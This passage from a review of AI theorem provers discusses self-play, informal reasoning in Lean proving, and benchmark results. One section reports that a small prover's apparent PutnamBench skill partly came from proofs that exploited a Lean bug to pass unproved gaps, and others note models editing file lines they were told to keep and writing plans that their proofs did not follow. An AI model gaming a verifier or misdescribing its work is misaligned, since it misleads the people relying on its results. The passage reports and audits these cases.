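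Their remedy, Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS), uses three copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B. The solver tries to solve a fixed set of 3,323 target problems, and the conjecturer writes simpler problems related to the unsolved targets. The third copy, the Guide, scores each of these new problems for relevance and clarity. The conjecturer's reward is the Guide's score multiplied by 1 − s, where s is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed. The reward is zero if every attempt fails or if the problem is among the easiest 30% in its batch. With the Guide, conclusions containing "or" remained about as common as in the target problems. For one unsolved target about the sides of a triangle, the conjecturer wrote a version that assumed an order for the side lengths, which is a useful case to settle first.

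After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model had solved more of the targets than a related model with 671 billion parameters solved in four attempts. This comparison heavily favours the small model, which had made about 1,600 attempts at each target and trained on the successes. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same targets is a better baseline. Curves that Bailey and colleagues fitted to both runs suggest SGS would eventually level off 7% higher, so the invented problems seem to have helped, but not dramatically.

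Bailey and colleagues set the Guide's standards by reading batches of invented problems, noting their flaws, and revising the Guide's instructions until it penalized those flaws. The targets were also translated from problems written by people. SGS therefore supports the claim that self-play needs human taste, though the taste is quite simple: a problem should be relevant, have a simple conclusion and contain no redundant assumptions. A conventional program could check at least some of this. If one worked as well as the Guide, the case for needing a language model here would be much weaker.

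Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, look for a mathematical substitute for taste. They treat theorems as points in a network and link two theorems when every prover in the class under study is nearly as likely to prove one as the other. The conjecturer takes random steps from known theorems to their neighbours. For any finite set A of theorems, let |∂A| be the number of links that leave A and deg(A) the total number of links at its members, counting a link twice if both ends are in A. If some constant κ satisfies κ|∂A| ≥ deg(A) for every such set, then under their other assumptions the number of provable theorems grows exponentially with the number of training rounds. A tree that keeps branching satisfies this condition, but a single long chain of theorems fails it because only two links leave any stretch of the chain, however long.

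Exponential growth isn't enough, because the new theorems could all be longer and longer sums. Chen and Li also count the theorems within τ steps of one the prover already has. If two provers each have six theorems, the one whose theorems belong to two separate clusters may have many more within reach. Their improved conjecturer is designed to increase this kind of diversity. This requires no human opinion about elegance, but a prover could still end up with a diverse collection of pointless theorems. The method also assumes that a program can efficiently list the neighbours of any theorem, and finding good variations on a known theorem is a large part of what STP's conjecturer learned from human mathematics.

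*CompassPlay* (2026) replaces the Guide's judgement with a measurement of the solver. Given a target that the solver has already proved, the conjecturer writes a new problem. The reward depends on whether training on that problem would change the solver in a similar direction to training on the target's verified proof. A variant also rewards novelty, so the conjecturer gains less by staying close to the target. *CompassPlay* compares these rewards with the SGS reward, with a reward for difficulty alone and with a conjecturer that doesn't learn, running each method once. The reward requires no judgement in words, but the solver and conjecturer both start from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, and the targets are the same 3,323 translated human problems that SGS used.

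## Reasoning in words while writing a formal proof

DeepSeek-Prover-V2, the starting point for the self-play runs in SGS and *CompassPlay*, can be prompted either to reason in English before writing Lean or to write only Lean. The weights and theorems are the same in both modes, so the difference in score comes closer to isolating the effect of written reasoning than a comparison between different provers would. But the model writes about ten times as much text when it reasons, so the extra computation, rather than the content of the reasoning, could explain some or all of the difference.

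### Where the words go

A prover can write a short thought before each tactic. In the proof that P and Q together imply Q and P, it might write "the goal has two halves, so prove them separately" and then `constructor`. Lean-STaR (2024) took this approach. *PROOFCOMPASS* (Wischermann, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes it as training a model to alternate informal reasoning with formal steps, and cites its results as part of the evidence that such training helps.

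DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 has two modes. In one, it starts with an informal plan for the whole proof, written in a Lean comment that the proof assistant ignores, and often adds shorter comments between the tactics. In the other, it writes only code. Xin and colleagues found that the first mode did better in most of their tests, although the difference on miniF2F after fine-tuning was small.

The plans became much longer in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025). Ren and colleagues made the first training examples with DeepSeek-V3, a general language model that could break a proof into steps but struggled to write complete Lean proofs. DeepSeek-V3 analysed each problem in English and then wrote a proof sketch in Lean, with `sorry` in place of the proof of each intermediate claim. A prover with 7 billion parameters tried to prove these claims. When it could prove every claim in the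 sketch of a theorem it had failed to prove whole, Ren and colleagues joined the pieces into a full proof and attached DeepSeek-V3's reasoning. Training on a few hundred such examples taught the new model to reason before writing a proof.

During the reinforcement learning that followed, the model made 32 attempts at each problem, and training made it more likely to produce attempts like the better ones. The reward depended mainly on whether Lean accepted the proof, so nobody graded the English for truth or clarity.

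Kimina-Prover and Goedel-Prover-V2, both from 2025, also learned to reason at length. According to Ren and colleagues, Kimina-Prover's developers prepared their examples in the opposite order. They collected finished formal proofs with matching informal ones, then had a general model write the thoughts that could have connected the two. Goedel-Prover-V2 can also revise a proof after reading Lean's error messages and reasoning about what went wrong. *Goedel-Prover-V2* (2025) reports that its 32-billion-parameter model solved 43 PutnamBench problems within 32 attempts each, and 57 when it could revise its proofs.

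### The same model with and without words

Ren and colleagues tested both modes at two model sizes. These are their scores on the miniF2F test problems, with the average length of an attempt.

| Model and mode | Tokens per attempt | 1 attempt | 32 attempts | 1,024 attempts | 8,192 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, without words | 443 | 55.5% | 68.0% | 73.2% | 75.0% |
| 7 billion, with words | 4,489 | 58.6% | 75.6% | 79.9% | 82.0% |
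| 671 billion, without words | 762 | 59.5% | 73.8% | 76.7% | 78.3% |
| 671 billion, with words | 6,752 | 61.9% | 82.4% | 86.6% | 88.9% |

On a single attempt, reasoning in words adds only two or three points to DeepSeek-Prover-V2's success rate. With more attempts, the gain grows to 10.6 points for the larger model and settles at about seven for the smaller one. To see how the gain can grow, suppose prover A always solves the same six problems out of ten and never solves the others, while prover B solves each of those six 95% of the time and two more 20% of the time. On one attempt, they average 60% and 61%. Within 32 attempts, B almost certainly solves eight problems, while A still solves six. Written reasoning seems to have made DeepSeek-Prover-V2 more like B. It hardly raised the average chance of success but spread the successes over more problems, perhaps because the model can begin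 each attempt with a different plan.

The two modes did not receive the same training, however. Ren and colleagues built the wordless mode by repeatedly adding its successful proofs to its training data. They then gave the mode with words a further stage of reinforcement learning, so part of its advantage may come from extra training. Two other features of the experiment make the effect of words look too small. The wordless mode's training included intermediate claims that DeepSeek-V3 had found by reasoning in English. In wordless mode, the larger model also sometimes added short English comments to its code unprompted, which partly explains why its proofs are longer than the smaller model's. Ren and colleagues think these comments resemble reasoning steps.

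Differences in training can matter more than whether a model reasons in words. The wordless 7-billion-parameter model solved 68.0% of miniF2F within 32 attempts, while a Kimina-Prover model of the same size that reasons in words solved 63.1%. *Goedel-Prover-V2* reports 84.6% in its abstract for a model with 8 billion parameters, which is higher than the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored with words. *MechMath* (2026) lists 78.3% for a Kimina-Prover with 8 billion parameters. Scores among small provers that all reason in words therefore differ by more than the scores of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's two modes.

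### Harder problems

On the informal-first view, words should matter most where a proof needs a new idea. PutnamBench is a better test of this than miniF2F. Ren and colleagues report these numbers of solved problems, out of 658.

| Model and mode | 32 attempts | 128 attempts | 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, without words | 11 | 15 | 23 |
| 7 billion, with words | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| 671 billion, without words | 9 | 11 | 16 |
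| 671 billion, with words | 22 | 33 | 49 |

Whether reasoning in words helps the larger model more on harder problems depends on how the gain is measured. On PutnamBench, the model solved three times as many problems with words as without them within 1,024 attempts. *Goedel-Prover-V2* lists 47 solved problems for the result with words, a difference too small to matter here. On miniF2F, words raised the model's total by only 13%, which suggests that the benefit grows with difficulty, but the model already solved 76.7% of that benchmark without words and so couldn't have tripled its score. Counting failures reverses the conclusion, since words eliminated 42% of the model's failures on miniF2F and only 5% on PutnamBench.

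Comparing the number of attempts needed avoids some of this trouble. On miniF2F, the larger model solved more problems with words in 32 attempts than without them in 8,192, so it would need over 256 times as many attempts to match that result without words. On PutnamBench it would need over 32 times as many. Both figures are lower bounds, because the wordless mode never matched the result with words, so they don't show which benchmark benefits more. On ProofNet, a set of undergraduate textbook problems, the wordless mode did match it, solving 31.2% in 1,024 attempts compared with 30.5% with words in 32.

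ProofNet is much harder for these models than miniF2F, yet reasoning in words made less difference on it. The kind of problem may matter more than its difficulty. A contest problem often depends on one trick, while a textbook exercise in topology may mainly require the right definitions and lemmas from the library. That would be consistent with the informal-first view. A more mundane explanation is that the model's training problems came mostly from high-school mathematics, so it had much more training in planning contest proofs than textbook ones.

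Reasoning in English helped solve only a few more problems in combinatorics, although a large benefit seemed likely there because AlphaProof's wordless search did worst in that subject. Ren and colleagues could run 77 problems from CombiBench, a collection of combinatorics problems. Within 16 attempts, the larger model solved 9 without reasoning in English and 12 with it. Even with that reasoning, 65 remained unsolved, so the difficulty of combinatorics can't come only from lacking an informal plan of the quality this model could write.

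The smaller model gained little from reasoning in words on the hardest contest problems. Its PutnamBench total with words rose only from 9 to 11 as the number of attempts increased 32-fold. On 15 problems from recent rounds of the AIME, a difficult American school contest, it solved one with or without words, while the larger model solved two without words and six with them. The smaller model's plans may have been too weak to help. The larger model also started from the general-purpose DeepSeek-V3 base and the smaller one from a base specialized in mathematics and code, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of broader pretraining. If the broader text led to better plans, writing in words is partly a way of using knowledge already in the weights.

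### Problems that only the wordless mode solved

The strangest PutnamBench result is that the small model solved 23 problems without reasoning in words. Ren and colleagues report that the 671-billion-parameter model had not solved 13 of these, which would bring the two models' combined total to 62. They presented this as a skill discovered through reinforcement learning. The small model often used two library entries about the sizes of sets, `Cardinal.toNat` and `Cardinal.natCast_inj`, which did not appear in the larger model's proofs. A technique learned through practice, without reasoning in words, would have been good evidence for the head-start view.

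Some of the proofs exploited a bug. Lean's `apply?` tactic helps people write proofs by searching the library for a lemma that fits the current goal. In a finished proof, it normally leaves a gap, as `sorry` does. Rute (2025) explained in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, on the Lean community's forum, that Lean 4.9.0, which DeepSeek had used, could miss this gap. If a proof combined `apply?` with a jump between levels of Lean's type system, Lean neither reported the gap nor passed the theorem to the kernel. Rute found the small model's supposed skill suspicious because `Cardinal.toNat` is one way to make such a jump.

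*LeanTree* (2025) identifies two of the invalid PutnamBench proofs, for problems from 2005 and 2007, and suggests that the exploit may explain why the small model beat the large one. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) also counts two invalid PutnamBench solutions from the small model, and one on miniF2F. In a later audit, reported in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026), Vamshi and Yang sampled new proofs from the 7-billion-parameter model and checked which axioms each one used. They had to discard 4 PutnamBench proofs at 32 attempts and 8 at 128.

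These counts come from different runs, so they can't be subtracted from the totals in the table. But they are larger than the wordless mode's reported lead over the mode with words, which was 2 problems at 32 attempts and 5 at 128. These results are therefore not good evidence that the small model proves more when it doesn't reason. The miniF2F comparison is more reliable, since Rute expected that score to change by only one problem.

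When only one mode finds a valid proof of a problem, the reason may be luck rather than a special ability. Two equally strong modes, each with a limited number of attempts, will usually each solve a few problems that the other misses. To show that reasoning in words hinders a particular proof, an experimenter would have to run both modes many more times on that problem and compare their success rates.

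### Words and computation

Comparing the modes at the same number of attempts favours the mode that reasons in words, because its attempts are much longer. Ren and colleagues' averages allow a rough correction for this.

When the smaller model reasoned in words, it solved 75.6% of miniF2F with 32 attempts and about 144,000 tokens. Without that reasoning, it solved 73.2% with 1,024 attempts and about 453,000 tokens, and 75.0% with 8,192 attempts and about 3.6 million tokens. The gap was wider for the larger model, which solved 82.4% with about 216,000 tokens of reasoning and proof, and 78.3% with 6.2 million tokens of proofs alone.

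When very little computation is available, writing proofs without words probably works better than reasoning in words. The smaller model uses as much computation for one attempt with words as for ten without them. Its wordless score rose from 55.5% at one attempt to 68.0% at 32. If each doubling of the attempts added the same number of points, ten wordless attempts would solve about 64%, compared with 58.6% for one attempt with words. The same estimate for the larger model gives about 68% without words, compared with 61.9% with them. For an easy theorem, then, writing several quick proofs may take less computation than reasoning through one in words. Ren and colleagues used the wordless mode to collect training data because it generates proofs much faster.

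This calculation is rough, because a token late in a long text takes somewhat more compute than an early one, and Lean has to check every additional attempt. It still shows that extra sampling can't explain the benefit of words at larger budgets, but it doesn't show that the benefit comes from language. Each wordless attempt starts again from the theorem, while a chain of thought lets the model build on what it has already worked out. The benefit may come from building on earlier work, which a model could also do by writing equations.

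A fairer control would give the wordless mode an equally long workspace and equal training, but allow only formal material in it, such as intermediate claims, trial calculations and abandoned proofs. Another version would fill the workspace with meaningless tokens, which provide only some extra computation. If the formal workspace did as well as the English one, Silver and Sutton's suspicion that human language is a poor medium for machine reasoning would look much more plausible. If the English workspace still did better, a likely reason would be that pretraining included far more mathematics in prose than in Lean.

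Provers can already put part of a plan into formal code. Lean's `have` command states an intermediate claim, which the prover then proves and uses. *daVinci-Prover* (2026) reports that the average number of these steps on difficult problems rose after an additional stage of training, from 5.13 to 9.57 in a model with 9 billion parameters and from 5.73 to 9.63 in one with 35 billion. More steps don't guarantee more proofs, because a useful plan has to contain the right claims, whether it is written in code or in words. *daVinci-Prover* also compares these models with a more successful DeepSeek model, which wrote more steps in total but at a lower density, and concludes that the number of steps alone can't explain its success.

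Vamshi and Yang kept the number of proof attempts fixed and varied how a system chose its plans. Their method builds a tree of plans in English. A language model proposes four possible next steps at each point, and a critic rates them. The prover then writes complete Lean proofs that follow the plan so far, and the search returns more often to plans with good ratings and successful proofs. With the 8-billion-parameter Goedel-Prover-V2, the method solved 26 PutnamBench problems within 32 attempts, compared with 18 when the same prover made 32 independent attempts. With 128 attempts, the method solved 36 and independent attempts solved 22. On miniF2F, the method solved 84.2% of problems within 32 attempts, compared with 82.4% for independent attempts.

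Searching over English plans clearly helped on the harder benchmark. But the critic and the model proposing the steps also generate text, so the search and the independent attempts may use different amounts of computation even when the number of attempts is the same. The search also uses Lean's results to choose which plans to pursue, whereas each independent attempt starts afresh. Searching over a tree of formal claims instead of English plans might have helped about as much.

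### Provers that write only tactics

Some of the text in a chain of thought may help a whole-proof prover keep track of the proof state, which a step-by-step prover can read from Lean. If so, reasoning in words partly makes up for not seeing the proof state, and it should help less when a prover can use Lean while writing the proof.

A step-by-step prover that only writes tactics can match one that reasons in English. Kripner and Straka cite a score of 82.4% on miniF2F for the smaller BFS-Prover-V2, from 2025. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 reached 82.0% at the same size, reasoning in English and using 8,192 attempts. The comparison is loose because the two systems were trained differently and their budgets are counted differently. Ren and colleagues list the original BFS-Prover's budget as 2,048 × 2 × 600, a product of search settings that doesn't convert neatly into whole proofs or tokens.

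Tactic-only search also scored higher before provers began to use long reasoning. *InternLM2.5-StepProver* (2024) reports 65.9% on miniF2F for a step-by-step prover, against 55.0% for DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 with a budget of 3,200. The gap was much smaller on ProofNet, at 27.0% against 25.3%.

BFS-Prover-V2 started from Qwen2.5, a general language model, so like AlphaProof it may use knowledge learned from prose, even though it writes none.

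Adding a planner to the 32-billion-parameter version of BFS-Prover-V2 raised its score on miniF2F from 86.1% to 95.1%. The planner was Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large general-purpose model. The nine-point gain is about as large as the gain DeepSeek-Prover-V2 got from reasoning in words. But the planner is a second, very capable model with its own pretraining and computation, so the gain can't be credited to the language of its plans. Kripner and Straka consider it an open question whether search with small models can compete with large language models at equal compute, and they suspect that the best approach may combine the two.

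### Whether the proof follows the plan

Even if a prover does better when it writes in words, the words need not be doing what they appear to do. One proof that Wischermann and colleagues print from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 shows how far they can drift apart. The theorem states that for positive x, y and z,

9/(x + y + z) ≤ 2/(x + y) + 2/(y + z) + 2/(z + x).

In its opening comment, the model proposes to use the fact that a sum of reciprocals of positive numbers is at least the reciprocal of their sum. This is true but much too weak. Applied to x + y, y + z and z + x, it shows only that the right-hand side is at least 1/(x + y + z), and the theorem's bound is nine times larger. The Lean code instead clears the denominators and calls `nlinarith`, with the squares of x − y, y − z and z − x as hints. The opening plan could not have produced this proof, although the shorter comments inside the code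 describe its steps accurately.

Ren and colleagues found a more general form of the problem. Early in reinforcement learning, DeepSeek-Prover-V2's proofs often had a different structure from the plan in its reasoning. Ren and colleagues added a consistency reward, which penalized the model unless its final proof contained every intermediate claim in the plan. They report that this made the proofs more accurate, especially for theorems that need many steps. So the plans contained useful information that the model had not been fully using. The need for an extra reward also shows that training on correct proofs doesn't automatically make a proof follow the reasoning that precedes it.

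Kimina-Prover's training examples call for similar caution, because someone who already has a proof can write a tidy account of how to find it that leaves out the false starts and the reasons for abandoning them. A model trained on such accounts may learn to explain proofs better than it learns to look for them. Reinforcement learning could correct this, since it strengthens only text that leads to an accepted proof, but it could equally preserve text that neither helps nor hurts the search.

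Vamshi and Yang's experiments with mixed teams of models suggest that the content of a plan affects the proof. Results consistently got worse when a different model proposed the intermediate steps, but using a different model as the critic sometimes helped. If the plan only gave the prover more tokens to process, it should hardly have mattered which model wrote it. A prover may follow plans best when they resemble its own.

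The finished proofs show less sign of careful planning. *TheoremBench* (Pham, Karimov and colleagues, 2026) tested four provers on classical theorems and the smaller results that support them. Pham and colleagues removed all the English from the successful proofs and compared the length of what remained with human-written Lean proofs. The typical proof was 16 times as long as the human one for Goedel-Prover-V2, 7.8 times for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, and 3.6 times for a distilled version of Kimina-Prover. They conclude that these provers often succeed by trying out tactics at length, without a compact plan.

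Proof length is only a rough guide, since a prover can follow a good plan and still spell out details that an expert would leave to a library lemma. The fourth prover, an older Goedel model that doesn't reason in words, wrote proofs only 1.44 times as long as the human ones. But it solved about 11% of the problems within 64 attempts, probably the easiest ones, while DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 46%. When Pham and colleagues supplied the supporting results as premises, the Goedel model's score on the main theorems stayed at 3.5%, while DeepSeek-Prover-V2's rose from 5.3% to 26.3%. Reasoning in words may help a prover decide how to use the facts it has, but the two models differ in too many other ways for the experiment to isolate that effect.

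## Informal proofs as plans for formal ones

When a prover reasons in words, its own mathematical judgement limits the quality of its plans. A person or a stronger model can instead write an informal proof in advance and give it to the prover, much as Gemini 2.5 Pro planned for BFS-Prover-V2. In some experiments a supplied proof turned repeated failure into success, but in others it made little difference or did harm. The informal-first view holds that a sound argument in words is most of the mathematics, so a prover that receives one should do much better. These results support this view only in part.

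### Draft, Sketch, and Prove, step by step

"Draft, Sketch, and Prove" (Jiang et al., 2022) set the pattern for this work with the three stages in its title. A convenient example is the first problem of the 1959 International Mathematical Olympiad, which is to prove that the fraction (21n + 4)/(14n + 3) is in lowest terms for every natural number n.

First, a person or a language model drafts an informal proof. For this problem the draft came from Minerva, a Google model trained on mathematical text, which used Euclid's algorithm:

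21n + 4 = (14n + 3) + (7n + 1)
14n + 3 = 2(7n + 1) + 1

Any common factor of 21n + 4 and 14n + 3 also divides 7n + 1, by the first equation, and therefore divides 1, by the second.

Next, Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, turns the draft into a proof sketch in Isabelle. The sketch states the two equations, then the claim that 7n + 1 and 1 have no common factor above 1, and then the theorem. Codex takes the format from three worked examples in its prompt, where phrases from the informal proof appear as comments beside the matching lines of code.

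Finally, a conventional program tries to fill every gap in the sketch, and the attempt fails if any gap remains. The program runs 11 standard tactics for up to ten seconds each and then calls Sledgehammer. In this case a basic tactic proved the first three claims, and the last one needed a longer proof that cites about ten library facts.

On the miniF2F test problems, the gap-filling program proved 20.9% on its own. With human-written informal proofs and 100 sketches per problem, the full method proved 39.3%, compared with 35.2% for the best earlier neural prover in Isabelle that Jiang and colleagues list. Current provers score far higher, but the ablations are still useful because few later experiments isolate the effect of the informal proof so cleanly.

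| What the system used | Test problems solved | Solved out of all 488 |
|---|---|---|
| Human informal proofs, comments, sketches and the program | 39.3% | 200 |
| No comments | 36.5% | 181 |
| No informal proofs and no comments | 34.0% | 178 |
| No sketches: Codex writes the complete formal proof | 30.3% | 154 |
| The program alone | 20.9% | about 95 |

The full method solved about 105 more problems than the program alone. When Codex had no informal proof and wrote its sketches straight from the problem statement, the method still solved about 83 of those 105. So most of the gain came from breaking the theorem into formal steps, and the informal proof added 22 problems. Without the comments, the method solved 181 problems with the informal proof and 178 without it, which suggests that the informal proof helped mainly when Codex could copy a piece of it next to the code it was writing. The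 other 83 problems were not solved independently of language, since Codex had trained on human text and its prompt still included the problem in English.

Minerva's drafts worked about as well as the human proofs. The method solved 199 problems with drafts from the largest Minerva model and 200 with human proofs. When Jiang and colleagues doubled the number of sketches, it solved 209 with Minerva's drafts and 203 with human proofs. Each problem had only one human proof but a hundred different Minerva drafts, and this variety seems to have made up for the drafts' lower quality. The method solved the 1959 problem with a Minerva draft but not with the human proof. Jiang and colleagues suspect that human proofs sometimes skip steps that the program can't fill in, which would make them worse plans for a prover than for a human reader.

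Many of the drafts were also wrong. Jiang and colleagues read 50 of Minerva's informal proofs that had led to valid formal ones and found errors in 21, including five that merely restated the conclusion. In 13 of those 21 cases the formal proof mostly didn't follow the draft, and in the other eight Codex corrected the mistakes or left them out. But these figures include problems that the program could solve without help. On the 27 problems where it couldn't, 21 drafts were entirely correct and six had small errors. Mistakes in a draft therefore do little harm when the problem is easy enough to solve without one, but on harder problems the draft usually has to be close to right.

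### A supplied solution that didn't help

In *FormalMATH*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested two versions of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, one from before its reinforcement learning and one from after. They gave the models natural-language solutions to 425 school and undergraduate problems and allowed 3,200 attempts at each problem.

| Version of the prover | Code only | Its own reasoning in words | Reasoning with a supplied solution |
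|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 50.6% | 49.2% |
| After reinforcement learning | 49.8% | 51.7% | 51.2% |

Small differences are weak support for Yu and colleagues' conclusion that human-written informal reasoning may add noise to formal proving. The gaps between the last two columns are about six problems for the first version and two for the second. Their main results also give 50.35% for the second version writing only code, apparently in the same set-up, so the score for one condition varies by as much as the gap they want to explain. Both versions also did better with a supplied solution than with no natural language.

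The choice of problems limited how much a plan could help. Yu and colleagues built the set by running the version trained with reinforcement learning on a larger collection and taking equal numbers of problems that it had solved and not solved, so it needed no plan for about half of the set.

Their main example is the claim that no integers x and y satisfy x³ + y⁴ = 7. When given a solution, the prover worked modulo 7, keeping only the remainders after division by 7, and failed. Using its own reasoning, it worked modulo 13 and succeeded. Yu and colleagues say the modulo 7 outline was right at a high level but left out details that Lean's tactics need.

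The outline is wrong. It correctly lists the possible remainders of a cube modulo 7 as 0, 1 and 6, but it lists those of a fourth power as 0, 1 and 2, omitting 4, which is the remainder of 3⁴ = 81. A more serious problem is that 7 leaves remainder 0, and a cube and a fourth power can add up to a multiple of 7, as in 6³ + 1⁴ = 217 = 7 × 31. No argument modulo 7 can therefore prove the theorem, however detailed it is.

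Working modulo 13 does prove it. Cubes leave remainders 0, 1, 5, 8 or 12, fourth powers leave 0, 1, 3 or 9, and no remainder from the first list plus one from the second equals 7 or 20. The prover's own plan succeeded because it was correct, and Lean rejected the false one. The example is good evidence that a prover can fail by following a bad plan, but it is weak evidence that natural language hinders formal proof.

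Wischermann and colleagues' system, ProofCompass, used informal proofs to slightly improve the version of the same prover trained with reinforcement learning. A Gemini model wrote an informal proof, a second query shortened it, and the summary replaced the prover's usual opening plan. Within 128 attempts, the share of miniF2F problems solved rose from 51.6% to 52.9%, or about three more problems.

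Wischermann and colleagues also tried giving the prover formal claims instead of an informal proof. After 16 failed attempts, Gemini picked up to five intermediate claims from the failed code, and the prover worked on each one separately. This raised the score to 53.3%, and using both the claims and the informal proof raised it to 55.3%. The prover alone needed 3,200 attempts to reach 54.9%, although that comparison leaves out the compute Gemini used. As in *Draft, Sketch, and Prove*, splitting the problem into formal pieces helped at least as much as explaining it in prose, though the differences here are too small to rank the two.

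### Nine problems that needed a better plan

In *Goedel-Architect*, Chung, Cai and colleagues (2026) report the most striking success for informal proofs. Their system starts with a blueprint, a graph of definitions and lemmas in Lean that leads up to the theorem. A prover works on the lemmas in parallel. For each one, it can use only the earlier results that the blueprint lists. If the prover fails on some lemmas, the system revises the blueprint around them and tries again. The language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash does all of this.

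Given only the formal statement, the system solved 242 of the 244 miniF2F test problems and 508 of the 672 in PutnamBench. Chung and colleagues then examined nine problems that it had failed to solve this way in 4 to 12 runs each: the two left over from miniF2F, three from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and four from the 2025 Putnam competition. They gave the system an informal proof by Gemini 3.1 Pro to build the first blueprint from, kept the other settings the same, and made a similar number of runs. It solved all nine problems, succeeding in one to four runs on each.

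Chung and colleagues call the guidance decisive on these problems. They suggest that the system struggled to find the right graph of lemmas from a formal statement when the argument depended on the whole structure at once, as in a proof about tilings or a long chain of divisibility facts. They admit that the system might have solved some of the nine without guidance if it had used much more computation.

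Because they picked problems on which earlier runs had failed, some improvement on a second try would be expected even if the informal proofs were useless. Suppose each run had a one-in-ten chance of success, with or without guidance. The chance of six failures in a row on a problem would then be about 53%. But the chance of solving all nine such problems, with six more runs on each, would be only about one in a thousand. Luck is therefore a poor explanation for the whole result, though it may explain one or two of the nine.

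"All nine" still overstates how reliably guidance works, because the list contains only problems that the system eventually solved. It omits a Putnam problem and two olympiad problems that stayed unsolved in the same contests. One of the olympiad problems is in geometry, which Chung and colleagues consider out of reach for a general Lean prover. The full PutnamBench results are more representative. With informal proofs and up to four attempts, the system solved 89 of the 164 remaining problems (54%), raising the total from 508 to 597. The extra attempts alone might have been enough to solve some of those 89.

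The comparison also introduces a different planner, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is probably a stronger model and may have trained on published solutions to several of these problems. The PutnamBench runs partly avoid this problem, because their informal proofs came from DeepSeek-V4-Flash itself or from its larger relative, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. But a separate process had generated and corrected those proofs, which takes further computation, and Chung and colleagues don't report how many of the 89 needed the larger model. Memorized solutions can't fully explain the results, because with Gemini's help the system solved three of the six problems from the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which took place after every model involved had finished training.

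Even without a supplied proof, the system still relied on natural language. Its instructions require an English statement and a complete English proof sketch for every lemma in the blueprint. When the prover gives up on a lemma, it must describe in prose what went wrong and how to fix it. On a 1985 Putnam problem, for example, it failed to show that a polynomial of degree five with five distinct integer roots and leading coefficient 1 must have at least three nonzero coefficients. Its explanation split the polynomials with fewer than three nonzero coefficients into cases: X⁵ alone has only the root 0, X⁵ + aXᵏ has 0 as a repeated root when k is 2 or more, X⁵ + a has at most one integer root, and X⁵ + aX has at most three. The next blueprint turned these cases into lemmas, and the prover proved all of them.

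The experiment therefore compares a strong informal plan with a weaker one, both written in English. It is good evidence that a prover can fail because of its own planning, and that it can succeed when given a better plan from elsewhere. It doesn't show that the plan has to be in words. To test that, someone could delete the English from the first blueprint of a successful run and give the system only the Lean lemmas. If the system still solved the nine problems, the useful part of Gemini's proof would be its choice of lemmas.

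### When a model can't write down what it knows

A good informal plan helps only if the prover can carry it out. In *FATE*, Jiang, He and colleagues (2025) tested language models on 200 abstract algebra problems. The easier half, FATE-H, is at the level of honours or graduate courses, and the harder half, FATE-X, is at or above the level of a doctoral qualifying exam. The models usually wrote a full informal proof before any Lean code, even when not asked for one. For each problem, experts graded one informal proof and Lean checked 64 formal attempts.

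| Model | FATE-H, informal | FATE-H, formal | FATE-X, informal | FATE-X, formal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71% | 0% | 33% | 0% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 48% | 2% | 8% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 39% | 3% | 9% | 0% |
| Kimina-Prover | 35% | 2% | 3% | 0% |

DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model, gave correct informal proofs for 71 of the FATE-H problems, about the same rate as the doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers who tried a sample of them under time pressure (73%). It produced no valid Lean proofs. Jiang, He and colleagues examined the formal attempts that followed its correct informal proofs. In 70 of the 71, DeepSeek-R1 cited library theorems that don't exist or misused ones that do, and in 70 it made errors in Lean's syntax or types. The code departed from the informal argument in none of these attempts, compared with three of 39 for DeepSeek-Prover-V2.

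So these models mostly followed their plans and failed at the translation. This is some evidence against the idea that formalizing an argument is routine once someone has it in words. In advanced algebra, formalizing includes finding the right definitions in the huge Mathlib library and satisfying Lean's strict rules about types, and more than a third of the FATE-X problems need definitions that Mathlib didn't have. A defender of the informal-first view could fairly reply that these are skills in using a particular program, not in mathematics.

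The test was also difficult because the models had to write each proof in one go, without searching Mathlib or reading Lean's error messages. In 63 of the 71 attempts, DeepSeek-R1 changed the opening lines of the file, which it was supposed to leave alone. Chung and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 6.5% of 200 PutnamBench problems within 32 attempts when it wrote proofs in one go, and 54.5% when it could search the library and check its code in Lean as it worked. Neither condition supplied an informal proof, so the model apparently had many adequate ideas that it couldn't formalize without these tools. The 2025 models' scores of zero on FATE may therefore reflect the lack of tools more than any lasting gap between informal and formal skill.

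Specialized training did weaken informal reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 were built from the same base model, but DeepSeek-Prover-V2, the specialized prover, wrote correct informal proofs far less often. Jiang, He and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 could sometimes find and repair a flaw in its argument, while DeepSeek-Prover-V2 tended to start over without making any meaningful change. They propose using one model to find the informal proof and another to formalize it.

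### Which models can use a hint

In *MathAdv*, Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues (2026) tested whether different kinds of model can use a much smaller piece of advice. Their benchmark has 321 problems from 13 areas of advanced mathematics, most of them with a multiple-choice question about which theorem or idea is most useful. One problem is to find the expected time until a biased random walk reaches one of two boundaries, and the useful result is the optional stopping theorem, which concerns the value of a fair game when a player stops. Yuan and colleagues turned the correct answers into hints and added them to the instructions for proving each problem's theorem in Lean.

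The hints helped two general-purpose models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-R1, and substantially hurt two specialized provers, both early versions of Goedel-Prover. Without hints, DeepSeek-R1 proved 10.9% of the problems and the two Goedel models proved 10.6% and 11.3%, so overall proving strength can't explain the difference.

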